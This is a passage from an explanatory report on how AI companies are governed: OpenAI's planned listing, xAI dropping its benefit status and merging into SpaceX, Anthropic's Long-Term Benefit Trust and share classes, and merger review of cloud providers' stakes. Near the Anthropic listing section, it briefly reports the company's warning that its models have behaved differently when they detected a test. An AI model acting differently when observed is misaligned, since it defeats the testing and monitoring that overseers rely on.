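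The Report Card lists two official responses. The US House Oversight Committee opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general asked the SEC to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public. In May 2026, EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to revisit the whole agreement in light of the trial evidence.

He may be able to do that, because his promise not to object to the recapitalisation depended on OpenAI having left out no material facts. He would need to show that OpenAI had kept these interests from his office. That would be difficult for at least some of the directors' ties, which watchdog groups had already published by the time of the agreement. The Cerebras contract came after the agreement, and the PBC's stockholders are the obvious people to challenge it. The nonprofit is one of the largest stockholders, but it would have to act through a board that includes Altman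 and D'Angelo.

### The planned stock market listing

On 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed plans with the SEC to go public, a week after Anthropic did the same (Law360's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic In Confidentially Filing IPO Plans* reports both). According to Sacra, an investment research site, OpenAI was aiming for a valuation of more than $1 trillion. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that it would be public in 2027 or sooner. It had not listed by early December 2026. A confidential filing lets SEC staff comment on a draft before the public sees it, so outsiders do not yet know what rights each class of shares would carry.

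A listing would not automatically require notice to the attorneys general. OpenAI could sell a large number of ordinary shares without triggering the 21-day rule. The nonprofit would have to approve most new kinds of shares that can vote on directors, but that approval alone would not require notice. Bonta's office might therefore have to ask about the listing in its quarterly meetings or wait for the published prospectus.

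The nonprofit should keep formal control of the PBC, since its right to appoint the PBC's directors does not depend on how much of the company it owns. But other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, and the nonprofit's protection against this weakens each time a sale of new shares reduces its percentage stake. At its estimated current holding of 22.3%, about 86% of the other shares would have to support a removal that it opposed, down from about 90% at closing. At 20%, the figure would be about 83%, which is still high.

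OpenAI has also proposed that AI companies give the US government 5% of their shares, but it has not made clear whether its own 5% would come from the nonprofit's stake. If it did, the nonprofit would lose more than a fifth of its stake, while the other shareholders would lose nothing.

The committee's approval right is less secure than the Class N shares because the nonprofit and the PBC could amend the contract that grants it. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm in its annual report that the contract will remain in force after a stock market listing.

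A listing would help in other ways. OpenAI would have to disclose significant deals in which its directors and executives have a personal interest, so the public would learn more about the Cerebras contract than it has from the memorandum. Stock exchanges also set their own tests for independent directors, but they don't require an independent majority at companies where one shareholder controls the election of the board. OpenAI might qualify for this exemption because of the nonprofit's special shares.

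The prospectus would also have to warn buyers that the PBC's directors are not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests on questions of safety. Investors who bought after reading this would have little ground to complain if the committee later held back a profitable model. They could still sell their shares, though, which would lower the value of the nonprofit's shares too.

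## xAI's loss of benefit status and its merger into SpaceX

OpenAI's charitable origins gave two attorneys general a reason to intervene, but Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, never had a charity behind it. Between May 2024 and June 2026, xAI gave up its benefit status, merged with a social network, became part of a rocket company and reached the stock market, all without an official having to decide whether these changes served the public.

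Musk formed xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, according to SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), an extract from the state's business register. It became a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC, and The Decoder quoted its stated purpose as a "material positive impact on society and the environment". That wording comes almost unchanged from Nevada's statutory definition of "general public benefit", so it commits xAI to what every Nevada benefit corporation must promise and includes nothing specific to AI.

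### How xAI dropped the status

By 9 May 2024 xAI had given up its benefit status, which it had held for at most fourteen months. Musk's first lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission was then before a California court. CNBC found the change in the Nevada secretary of state's records and reported it in 2025, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Until then hardly anyone outside the company seems to have noticed. In May 2025 Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the AI companies that were public benefit corporations, and xAI's lawyers in a lawsuit still described it as one.

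A Nevada benefit corporation can give up its status by deleting one statement from its articles of incorporation. Under Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations*, the deletion needs two-thirds of the votes in every class of shares, including classes that normally can't vote. The same majority must approve a merger that would end the status, or a sale of substantially all the company's property outside its usual business, so the owners can't use either one to avoid the vote. But the chapter gives no official a say in the decision, and it does not require the company to tell its customers, its employees or the public.

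If xAI followed this procedure, its shareholders knew about the change and at least two-thirds of each class approved it. xAI has not published the vote. Its outside investors probably could have blocked the change, at least if they held their own class of shares, but evidently did not.

A shareholder who voted against ending xAI's benefit status may have had no way to make the company buy their shares. When a Nevada company becomes a benefit corporation, dissenting shareholders can demand that it buy them out at market value. They have no matching right when a company drops that status by amending its articles, even if they invested because of its public mission. The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Right of stockholder to dissent from certain corporate actions* generally lets dissenters demand fair value after a merger, but after an ordinary vote only if the company's own documents or its board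 allow it.

### The lower threshold in Delaware

Delaware once had a similar safeguard. The Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) required two-thirds of the voting stock to approve before a PBC could give up that status. It also let some shareholders ask a court to value their shares, but only when their company was becoming a PBC. Delaware repealed both rules on 16 July 2020. Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) explains that a company now needs only a simple majority of the voting stock to become a PBC or give up the status, unless its certificate requires more.

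The main aim was to attract companies to the form. According to Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020), the valuation right had often deterred companies from converting, because they might have to pay cash to shareholders who objected. Almost every state with a benefit corporation law had also required a supermajority. Making the form easier to leave may well persuade more boards to try it, but this also weakens the promise for anyone relying on it.

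The difference is largest when a founder holds most of the votes. Suppose investors and staff own 900 million Class A shares with one vote each, and the founder owns 100 million Class B shares with ten votes each. The founder owns a tenth of the company but has 1 billion of the 1.9 billion votes, about 53%. The board, which the founder can elect, proposes to drop benefit status.

| Rule | Approval needed | Class A votes the founder must win |
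|---|---|---|
| Delaware since July 2020 | More than half of all votes | None |
| Delaware just before that | Two-thirds of all votes | About 267 million (30% of the class) |
| Nevada | Two-thirds of each class | 600 million (67% of the class) |

In Delaware, the founder can now end the commitment even if every other shareholder objects. In Nevada, holders of slightly more than 300 million Class A shares could block that decision. They have a reason to do so only if they value the mission, and investors who expect the mission to cost them money will vote with the founder.

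### The mergers with X and SpaceX

On 28 March 2025 xAI acquired X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk also controlled. The merger did not restore xAI's benefit status. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX bought the combined company in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion (Philyaw and Curriden, 2026, *Dallas Dealmaker Co-Leads Earth-Shattering $1.25T SpaceX Merger*).

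In 2026 companies normally had to notify the US competition authorities of deals worth more than $133.9 million. But *The $1.25 Trillion Deal That Skipped the Line* (Patel, 2026) points to an exemption for deals in which the same person controls the buyer and the target. Control generally means holding at least half the votes or the right to choose half the directors. Musk had about 79% of SpaceX's votes and a controlling stake in xAI. Neither company has confirmed whether it filed a notice. xAI's merger with X could have qualified for the same exemption. SpaceX's draft prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes both mergers as between companies "under common control".

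A smaller deal supports Patel's reading. Tesla had invested in xAI and obtained clearance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to exchange that stake for SpaceX shares. Munene reports in *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Equity After FTC Clearance* that the FTC's filings of 11 March 2026 list Tesla as the buyer and Musk as the seller. Such filings normally name whoever ultimately controls the company, so the FTC apparently treated SpaceX as controlled by Musk. If so, the agency had to clear Tesla's small shareholding but may never have received a filing about the $250 billion merger that led to that shareholding.

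The exemption removes only the duty to notify, so the government could still sue to undo the merger. It would struggle to show harm to competition, because a rocket and satellite company and an AI developer barely competed. Patel's more interesting argument is that if computing in orbit became much cheaper than on the ground, SpaceX could favour its own models over those of rivals who needed the same capacity. SpaceX has applied to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres, and it expects to start deploying AI computing satellites as early as 2028. An agency would have to show a court that this harm to rivals was likely, although nobody has yet proved the technology at commercial scale.

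Shareholders had their own complaint, because Musk was on both sides of the deal. Each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share, and a higher price for xAI would have left SpaceX's other owners with less of the combined company. Patel describes Delaware's demanding test for such conflicts, which requires the controlling owner to prove that both the process and the price were fair. That test did not directly govern the merger, because SpaceX is a Texas company and xAI was formed in Nevada. It could matter in a separate Delaware case, in which a pension fund that owns Tesla shares accuses Musk of diverting Tesla's AI chips to xAI. The fund wants him to hand his xAI stake to Tesla, which would compensate Tesla's shareholders but give the public no say over what xAI builds.

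After the merger, xAI's parent became a limited liability company, a form that Nevada's benefit corporation chapter does not cover. Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* that the business took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026.

### SpaceX's stock market listing

SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026. The listing raised $75 billion at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion and was the largest ever, according to 金融界's *马斯克AI公司更名，正式变为SpaceXAI* (2026). The SEC reviewed only the company's disclosure.

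The listing gave SpaceX's many new shareholders little power. When the company filed its listing plans in May, Musk held 85.1% of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each (investingLive, 2026). Holders of those shares also elect 51% of the directors, and only they can remove him from the board. Because Musk controls the company, SpaceX is exempt from its stock exchange's rule on independent directors, although its board counted five of its eight directors as independent.

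Suing is even harder. The bylaws that SpaceX described to investors let shareholders sue on the company's behalf only if they own at least 3% of its shares. At the listing valuation, that stake is worth about $53 billion, whereas $2 million of stock is enough to bring a balancing claim at a listed Delaware PBC. SpaceX's shareholders also give up jury trials and, unless the company agrees, class actions. Texas law also presumes that directors acted properly, and a shareholder suing them must prove a breach of duty involving fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers.

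Nothing in SpaceX's corporate form now commits the AI business to a public purpose. The prospectus describes Grok, its family of AI models, as part of a mission to advance humanity's understanding of the universe, but the public cannot enforce that mission, just as it could not enforce Google's motto "Don't Be Evil". SpaceX may still have safety and reporting duties under laws it lists, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Those laws do not depend on whether a developer is a benefit corporation.

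In October 2026, the boards of Tesla and SpaceX formed special committees to explore a merger (Dow, 2026, *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders*). Musk owned only about 18% of Tesla early in the year, so the exemption for companies with the same controller probably would not apply, and the companies would have to notify the competition authorities before merging.

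### What benefit status would have changed

Sceptics doubted from the start that xAI's status meant much. Gizmodo suggested that the form might even give a company legal advantages, quoting Nevada's rule that "no person may bring an action" against a benefit corporation or its directors. The rule covers claims that the company failed its public purpose. The company can still bring such a claim, as can a director, a shareholder with at least 2% of a class of shares, an owner of at least 5% of a parent company, or anyone the company's own documents authorise. They can't win damages from the company for its failure to create a public benefit.

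xAI's data centres near Memphis, Tennessee, are a useful test of what the status might have done. Civil rights and environmental groups sued over the gas turbines that power one of them, alleging that xAI ran 27 without the necessary permits. Techdirt's *Xai stories* puts the later number at 57. As a benefit corporation, xAI's directors would have had to consider the environment and the communities around its facilities. But Nevada does not tell directors how much weight to give each interest, so they could have considered the neighbours' health and run the turbines anyway. The neighbours could not have sued them for it under the benefit corporation law. The groups could sue under the Clean Air Act, a federal pollution law, whatever xAI's corporate form. In June 2026 the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it threatened national security.

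Benefit status would also have required xAI to publish a yearly report. A Nevada benefit corporation must send the report to its shareholders and post it on its website, if it has one. The company must assess its social and environmental performance against a standard set by an independent body, and the directors must state whether they think it failed its purpose. The statute lets the company make the assessment itself and requires no audit, although The Decoder reported that an outsider must make it. If xAI's financial year was the calendar year, its first report would have been due around the end of April 2024, and xAI was no longer a benefit corporation days later.

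Defenders of benefit status value it mainly because it protects directors. Potter Anderson notes that directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider other people's interests only as far as this serves stockholders in the long run. In a 2010 case, a Delaware judge held the directors of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, to that rule. Benefit status frees directors from the rule, which helps a board whose stockholders want more profit than the mission allows.

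xAI needed this protection much less, because Musk controlled the company and Nevada already lets directors of ordinary companies consider other interests. For xAI, then, the status amounted to a yearly report, a duty to consider the public and a vote before leaving. A determined group of investors might have made something of these, but the people they were meant to benefit could not enforce any of them.

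DeepMind's founders relied on promises with even less legal backing. When Google bought the London AI laboratory in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology, but it never made the members' names public. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, because they did not think a single company should control very powerful AI. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks. The agreement to create the ethics board was private, so even if it was legally binding, only Google and the sellers could have enforced it, and DeepMind's founders now worked for Google. Britain's investment screening law would probably cover a similar purchase today, but it would not let ministers block the deal over a weak ethics board.

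## Anthropic's trust and its stock market listing

Anthropic's founders wrote a safeguard into their company's shares while they still controlled it, whereas DeepMind's founders tried to bargain for independence after they had sold their company. In 2023 Anthropic's founders gave a group of outsiders with no financial stake in the company the right to elect some of its directors, and eventually most of them. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, the founders kept this arrangement but also gave themselves a majority of the ordinary votes. No law required the safeguard, so its strength depends on documents that Anthropic and its lawyers drafted.

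### The trust as Anthropic designed it

Anthropic explained its reasons for the trust in 2023 in terms of externalities, the effects a deal has on people who took no part in it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company, but the general public can't. Only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, so directors have good reason to put stockholders first. Anthropic expected the externalities of AI to be exceptionally large. Its status as a public benefit corporation allows its directors to weigh them, but doesn't make the directors answerable to the people who would be harmed.

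The company's solution was the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees. Its lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law. Its trustees must pursue a purpose, which Anthropic matched to its own, rather than manage property for particular beneficiaries as trustees normally do. They must use their powers to make sure the company balances profit against its mission and the interests of the people it affects.

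Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They can ask Anthropic for any information they reasonably need, though it may refuse for reasons such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense.

The trust's main power comes from a special class of stock, Class T, which at first let it elect one of Anthropic's five directors. That number would rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money, and Anthropic promised the trust a majority within four years. The trust must also receive advance notice of certain major decisions. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, these include transferring a sufficiently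 capable model to someone else.

Morley and colleagues identify two kinds of party that can enforce the trust agreement: the company itself, and groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The trust is supposed to restrain both, so they might sue trustees who abused their powers but would have little reason to sue trustees who were too timid. Neither represents the public. The attorneys general could negotiate with OpenAI because they supervised its charity, but they have no such role at Anthropic, which has never been a charity.

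The lawyers also provided ways to change the trust. The trustees could agree on an amendment with the stockholders or, until the trust gained its board majority, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority would grow as the trust gained power. Anthropic called this route a "failsafe", because the design was experimental and might turn out badly.

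### Doubts about the failsafe

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique on the blog AI Lab Watch, focused on the failsafe that lets stockholders overrule or abolish the trust. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, so outsiders could not tell how many stockholders this would take. If a few large investors held enough shares, they might do it easily.

Some of the voting thresholds became public after Zach Stein-Perlman obtained Anthropic's certificate of incorporation from the state of Delaware. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, also on AI Lab Watch, stockholders could approve a change to the trust's rights in two ways. One required specified majorities of several groups, including 75% of the votes of most investors with preferred stock. The other required 85% of all votes, excluding the trust's. At least 75% of the board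 also had to agree. Once the trust had elected most of the directors, investors would have needed some of those directors' support to meet that condition.

These protections were strong but covered only the certificate, and the unpublished trust agreement might have contained an easier way to override the trust. By October 2026, loops could find nothing in the latest certificate that let other shareholders do so, and concluded that any such power must be in the trust agreement. Later that month, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in German, still called the trust opaque.

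The trust has also been slow to use the powers it clearly has. Kingston notes in a comment on the earlier critique that the trust gained its board majority on 14 April 2026, well before the deadline, by appointing Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. But Jay Kreps, another of the trust's four directors, resigned in May, and loops reported on 7 October that his seat was still empty. This left the board with three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by other shareholders, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat.

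### The five classes of share

In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company described its structure as "novel". It filed this document, which includes the prospectus for investors, on 26 October. There are five classes of share:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share | Yes |
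| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The founders' single Class F share, which was new, carries a fixed percentage of the total votes, so selling more shares to the public can't dilute its voting power. If investors hold 10 billion Class A shares, the Class F share carries about 10.04 billion votes, and if Anthropic doubles the number of Class A shares, the founders' votes double too. Anthropic warned investors that Class A votes would rarely affect a stockholder decision or a board election (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg,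 Elon Musk*).

The founders need Class F because they own relatively little of the company. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg. The company's Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million Class N shares, or about 5% of Anthropic, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. The seven founders therefore own about 10% between them, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their holding. If they do, they will own about 2% of Anthropic but still have more than half of the general votes.

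Someone who gives shares away may still keep the votes attached to them. Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities, according to exhibits to the filing described in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

Most of the founders must agree on how to vote the Class F share. If they don't, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Public shareholders could then affect the result, but only because the founders disagreed.

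### Who would win a dispute

Most accounts, including Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), count four of the seven directors as the trust's and three as the founders'. But according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the trust elects only three directors by itself, and the founders have enough votes to elect three others even if every public shareholder objects. The trust nominates the seventh with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee.

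So the trust's majority depends on a director whom the founders can veto. If the trust and the founders could not agree on anyone, the seat might stay empty, leaving the board split three to three. If Anthropic has kept its old rule that the chief executive breaks ties, the founders could do better by rejecting every candidate than by accepting one they disliked.

Removing a director works in much the same way. The trust, but not the founders or the public, can vote out the three directors it elects by itself. To remove the seventh, it needs the nominating committee's consent. If that director began siding with the founders' three, the trust's directors would be outvoted four to three, and the trustees could not replace the seventh on their own. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, told the Associated Press that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority".

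The outcome of a dispute over the trust's own powers is less certain. Delaware law normally gives a class of shares a separate vote on any amendment to the certificate that would harm its rights, so the trust could probably block an amendment that directly reduced the rights of Class T. To overcome that, the founders would need a special override such as the 2023 failsafe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

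The filing's cover page is consistent with this, since it gives employees votes on "certain limited matters", but it doesn't list those matters or the majorities they require. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), another newsletter reading of the filing, similarly describes the employees' votes as covering "specified protections". Mowshowitz's conclusion is therefore plausible, but the cover page alone doesn't prove it.

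If he is right, employees now have much of the power that the failsafe gave to investors. They may care more about safety than the average investor, and many joined Anthropic because of its mission. But they also work for the founders, and those who own shares would lose money if the trust held the company back. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all employees sided with the chief executive against the board that had dismissed him.

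Selling the company would normally need the approval of both the board and a majority of stockholders' votes. The founders control a majority of those votes, so a hostile bidder would fail even after buying every share on the market. If the founders wanted to sell and the trust's three directors objected, the seventh director would cast the deciding vote on the board. The trust would get advance notice if Anthropic has kept that right, but this would not let it block the sale.

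Public shareholders who wanted to accept a high offer could not force a sale. They would also struggle to sue over a refusal, because the Court of Chancery held in *Drakes Landing* that PBC directors have no duty simply to get the best price.

The founders also have enough votes to end Anthropic's PBC status, as xAI ended its benefit status in Nevada, unless Anthropic's certificate requires more than the simple majority set by Delaware law. The board would have to propose the change first, and the trust could block it at that stage only if the seventh director voted with the trust's other three directors.

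### When the founders leave

The Class F share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven co-founders still at Anthropic. Until then, the co-founders who remain control all of its votes. If only three remained, two of them could decide how to cast 50.1% of the general votes, even if they had given away nearly all their own shares.

After the share lapses, public shareholders will have much more say over the directors the trust doesn't elect. But the board will also split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Investors might need three annual meetings to replace all the directors they elect. Many companies once used staggered boards to resist hostile takeovers, but most large US companies now elect all their directors every year.

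Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, because the trust's share has no expiry date. But he thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and its membership supports that view. In October 2026 it had one empty seat and four trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

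The current trustees are experienced and independent, but none has made a career in AI safety research. The original five included Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Only Shah remains from that group. The trustees have good reason to fill the empty seat with a specialist, because their successors may one day have to judge Anthropic's safety decisions without the founders.

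### Is the trust too weak?

Anthropic defends the founders' votes by arguing in its filing, quoted by KSL, that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The company can point to some decisions that lost it revenue, which ordinary shareholders might not have accepted. Berkeley Law professor Gadinis (2026) recounts that Anthropic held back its most capable model until it had built safeguards, and clashed with the US government to preserve its ban on using its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

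Special founder votes are also common. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with unequal votes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class have slightly trailed. That may be because founders of unusually promising companies can demand better terms. High returns are evidence about investors' interests, but Anthropic set out to solve a different problem.

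Several critics who spoke to The Verge doubt that the trust can do much (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*). A former employee did not believe that it had "any meaningful power". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, pointed out that trustees have no authority over daily decisions.

According to Popular AI, Anthropic states explicitly in its filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Tangermann writes that the trust can delay or stop the release of a model, and Bilanz reports that it can stop company decisions, but both seem to overstate its power. To halt a release, Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace those they have the power to replace, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt one itself.

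Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. In October its members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust had appointed Narasimhan and, as far as loops could tell, Liddell. But it is unclear whether the board must approve the release of a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on this.

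In a podcast, *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10* (Frazier, 2026), Frazier and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School discussed what would make a company's commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Frazier called Anthropic's structure one of the most interesting experiments he had seen in corporate governance, but also "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character.

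Anthropic's commitment should hold up well against its shareholders. The trust and the founders together elect the whole board, so public investors can't replace directors who put safety first. The commitment is weaker against the founders, who elect three directors, can veto a fourth and may be able to overrule the trust with employees' help. If the founders and trustees agreed on a reckless course, nobody else could stop them from inside the company. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, similarly told The Verge that people either trust these two groups to balance society's interests properly or they don't.

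Neither group can protect Anthropic from pressure that comes through contracts. By November it had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Its revenue in the quarter to September was $17 billion. Anthropic must grow rapidly to pay for those commitments, whatever its shareholders think. Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, which gives it some financial influence even though its Class N shares carry no votes.

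### What the listing required

Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft registration statement in June 2026, which gave it the option to go public once the agency finished its review. When it published the filing in October, Anthropic (2026) said it could not sell any shares until the registration took effect. The review covered only disclosure, so nobody had to decide whether the trust was strong enough or whether the founders had too many votes.

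The prospectus cover carries the standard warning that no regulator has approved or disapproved of the shares. Nasdaq's rules did not prevent the arrangement either. Because the trust controls the election of most directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some requirements, including the requirement to have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that can veto the seventh director, which gave the founders more influence over one of the trust's seats.

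Anthropic sold shares at $83 each. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), it raised $81.3 billion from the offering and another $26 billion from a private placement, breaking the record SpaceX had set in June. At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.4 trillion, and investors in the public offering bought a little under 6% of it. The shares in the Public Benefit Fund were worth about $70 billion, though like other Class N shares they have no ordinary votes.

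The public did learn a lot from the listing, because Anthropic had to describe its share classes, finances and main risks, and to file important contracts. Gadinis notes Anthropic's warnings that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, that its monitoring does not cover every deployment, and that it may lose visibility into its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. He considers monitoring the weakest part of Anthropic's governance, because companies that discover a failure often hide it.

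The listing will also make future structural changes harder to hide. A listed company generally has to publish an amendment to its certificate within four business days, and to inform shareholders before they vote on one. When xAI, then a private company, dropped its benefit status in 2024, hardly anyone outside noticed for about a year. Anthropic has also changed the public benefit named in its certificate. Willison (2026) compared the versions that Stein-Perlman had obtained and found that the 2021 wording promised the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions promised humanity's long-term benefit. That change looks harmless, but outsiders had to request the documents from Delaware to find it.

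But disclosure does not oblige Anthropic to keep its trust. If the people with enough votes decide to weaken it, securities law requires the company to describe the change accurately, but gives members of the public no claim if the change harms them. Accurate warnings also protect the company, because someone who bought Class A shares after reading that the founders would control the vote has little basis to complain about that control.

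### Who can now sue over the mission

The listing also greatly reduced the amount of stock that stockholders need to sue over Anthropic's mission. Stockholders of a private PBC need a 2% stake to bring a balancing claim, which at the listing price would be about $28 billion of stock. Even a co-founder with 240 million shares would own only about 1.4% and would need other stockholders to join the claim.

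Now that Anthropic is listed, stockholders can bring a case if they hold $2 million of stock. At $83 a share, that is 24,097 shares, or about 1/700,000 of the company. Stockholders can combine their holdings to reach the threshold, so a group of employees could bring a case together. A charity could also buy shares in order to bring one.

Winning would be much harder, because Delaware's lenient test protects most decisions by informed directors who have no conflict of interest. A plaintiff might argue that the founders' shareholdings create a conflict, but most of the directors are not founders. Anthropic's warnings about gaps in its monitoring could help a plaintiff show that the board knew of a danger and did too little, but could also help the board show that it had made an informed decision.

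## Cloud companies' stakes in AI developers under merger law

Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic that carry no ordinary votes, and Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI without gaining a vote on its board. All three also sell these developers computing power for their models. Between 2023 and 2025, competition authorities in Britain, Germany, the European Union and the United States examined these partnerships. None ordered any change, and the European authorities mostly concluded that they had no power to review the partnerships as mergers.

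### When a minority stake counts as a merger

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal only if it brings two businesses under common ownership or control. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) lists three levels of control:

- **Material influence:** the investor can influence the other company's commercial policy, perhaps through its votes, a board seat or a contract on which the company depends.
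- **De facto control:** the investor can determine that policy, even without a majority of the votes.
- **A controlling interest:** the investor has outright legal control.

The law firm analysis *Open and shut*, by Macfarlanes, explains that reaching any of these levels can count as a merger, and so can moving from one level to a higher one. But material influence covers a wide range, so an investor can gain much more power without reaching the next level. The CMA also has only four months to open a full inquiry, starting when the merger happens or when its main facts become public, whichever is later.

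The deal must be big enough as well. In 2024 the target needed UK turnover of more than £70 million, or the two companies together had to supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. Other authorities draw the line elsewhere:

| | Weakest link that can count | Main further condition |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Material influence | UK turnover or share of supply |
| Germany | Material influence on competition | Turnover, or a high price and substantial activity in Germany |
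| EU | Control on a lasting basis | Turnover |
| US | Any purchase of shares or assets | The deal may substantially lessen competition |

US merger law covers even the smallest stakes, but companies don't have to report all of them. The notification rules mainly cover voting shares, so a company can buy billions of dollars of non-voting stock without telling the authorities in advance. The FTC counted 616 acquisitions over about a decade that the five largest technology companies had not needed to report. Of these, 94 were above the size threshold for reporting, according to the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

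### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

The CMA began looking at Microsoft and OpenAI on 8 December 2023, three weeks after the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman. Microsoft had hired him within days and offered jobs to his staff, so officials suspected it had gained control of OpenAI's commercial policy. They worried Microsoft might restrict rivals' access to OpenAI's models, which were widely thought to be the best available.

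Microsoft acknowledged that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. This probably helped its case, because the four-month limit for reviewing the 2019 deal had long since expired and the CMA could act only if Microsoft had since gone from material influence to de facto control. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence. In September 2024 it changed its account and described levers that Microsoft held over five critical inputs, which the CMA redacted from its published decision.

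Microsoft's formal rights were weak. It had the kind of vetoes that protect any large investor. Its 2019 and 2021 contracts also let it appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but it never used that right and lost it in 2023. It gained a non-voting observer seat that December and gave it up in July 2024.

The CMA also read internal documents about Altman's dismissal. The board had given Microsoft less than an hour's notice, and Microsoft then had very little direct contact with the directors. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but most of OpenAI's staff were also threatening to leave. The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events".

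Supplying computing power gave Microsoft a stronger hold over OpenAI. OpenAI had to buy all its computing power from Microsoft until January 2025, when Microsoft agreed to a right of first refusal on new capacity instead. Microsoft also let OpenAI build data centres with other companies, including through Stargate, a joint venture with SoftBank and Oracle. But OpenAI still had to use Microsoft's cloud to sell software developers access to its models.

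Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, with AGI among the exclusions. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a software company that competed with one of Microsoft's products, and the collaboration did not go ahead. However, OpenAI made a deal with Apple, found new investors and launched a business version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's own customers.

On 5 March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but could not determine its policy. Microsoft's level of control had therefore not changed since 2019, so no new merger had taken place and the CMA had no power to investigate further. It never decided whether OpenAI's UK business was large enough for a review or whether the partnership harmed competition.

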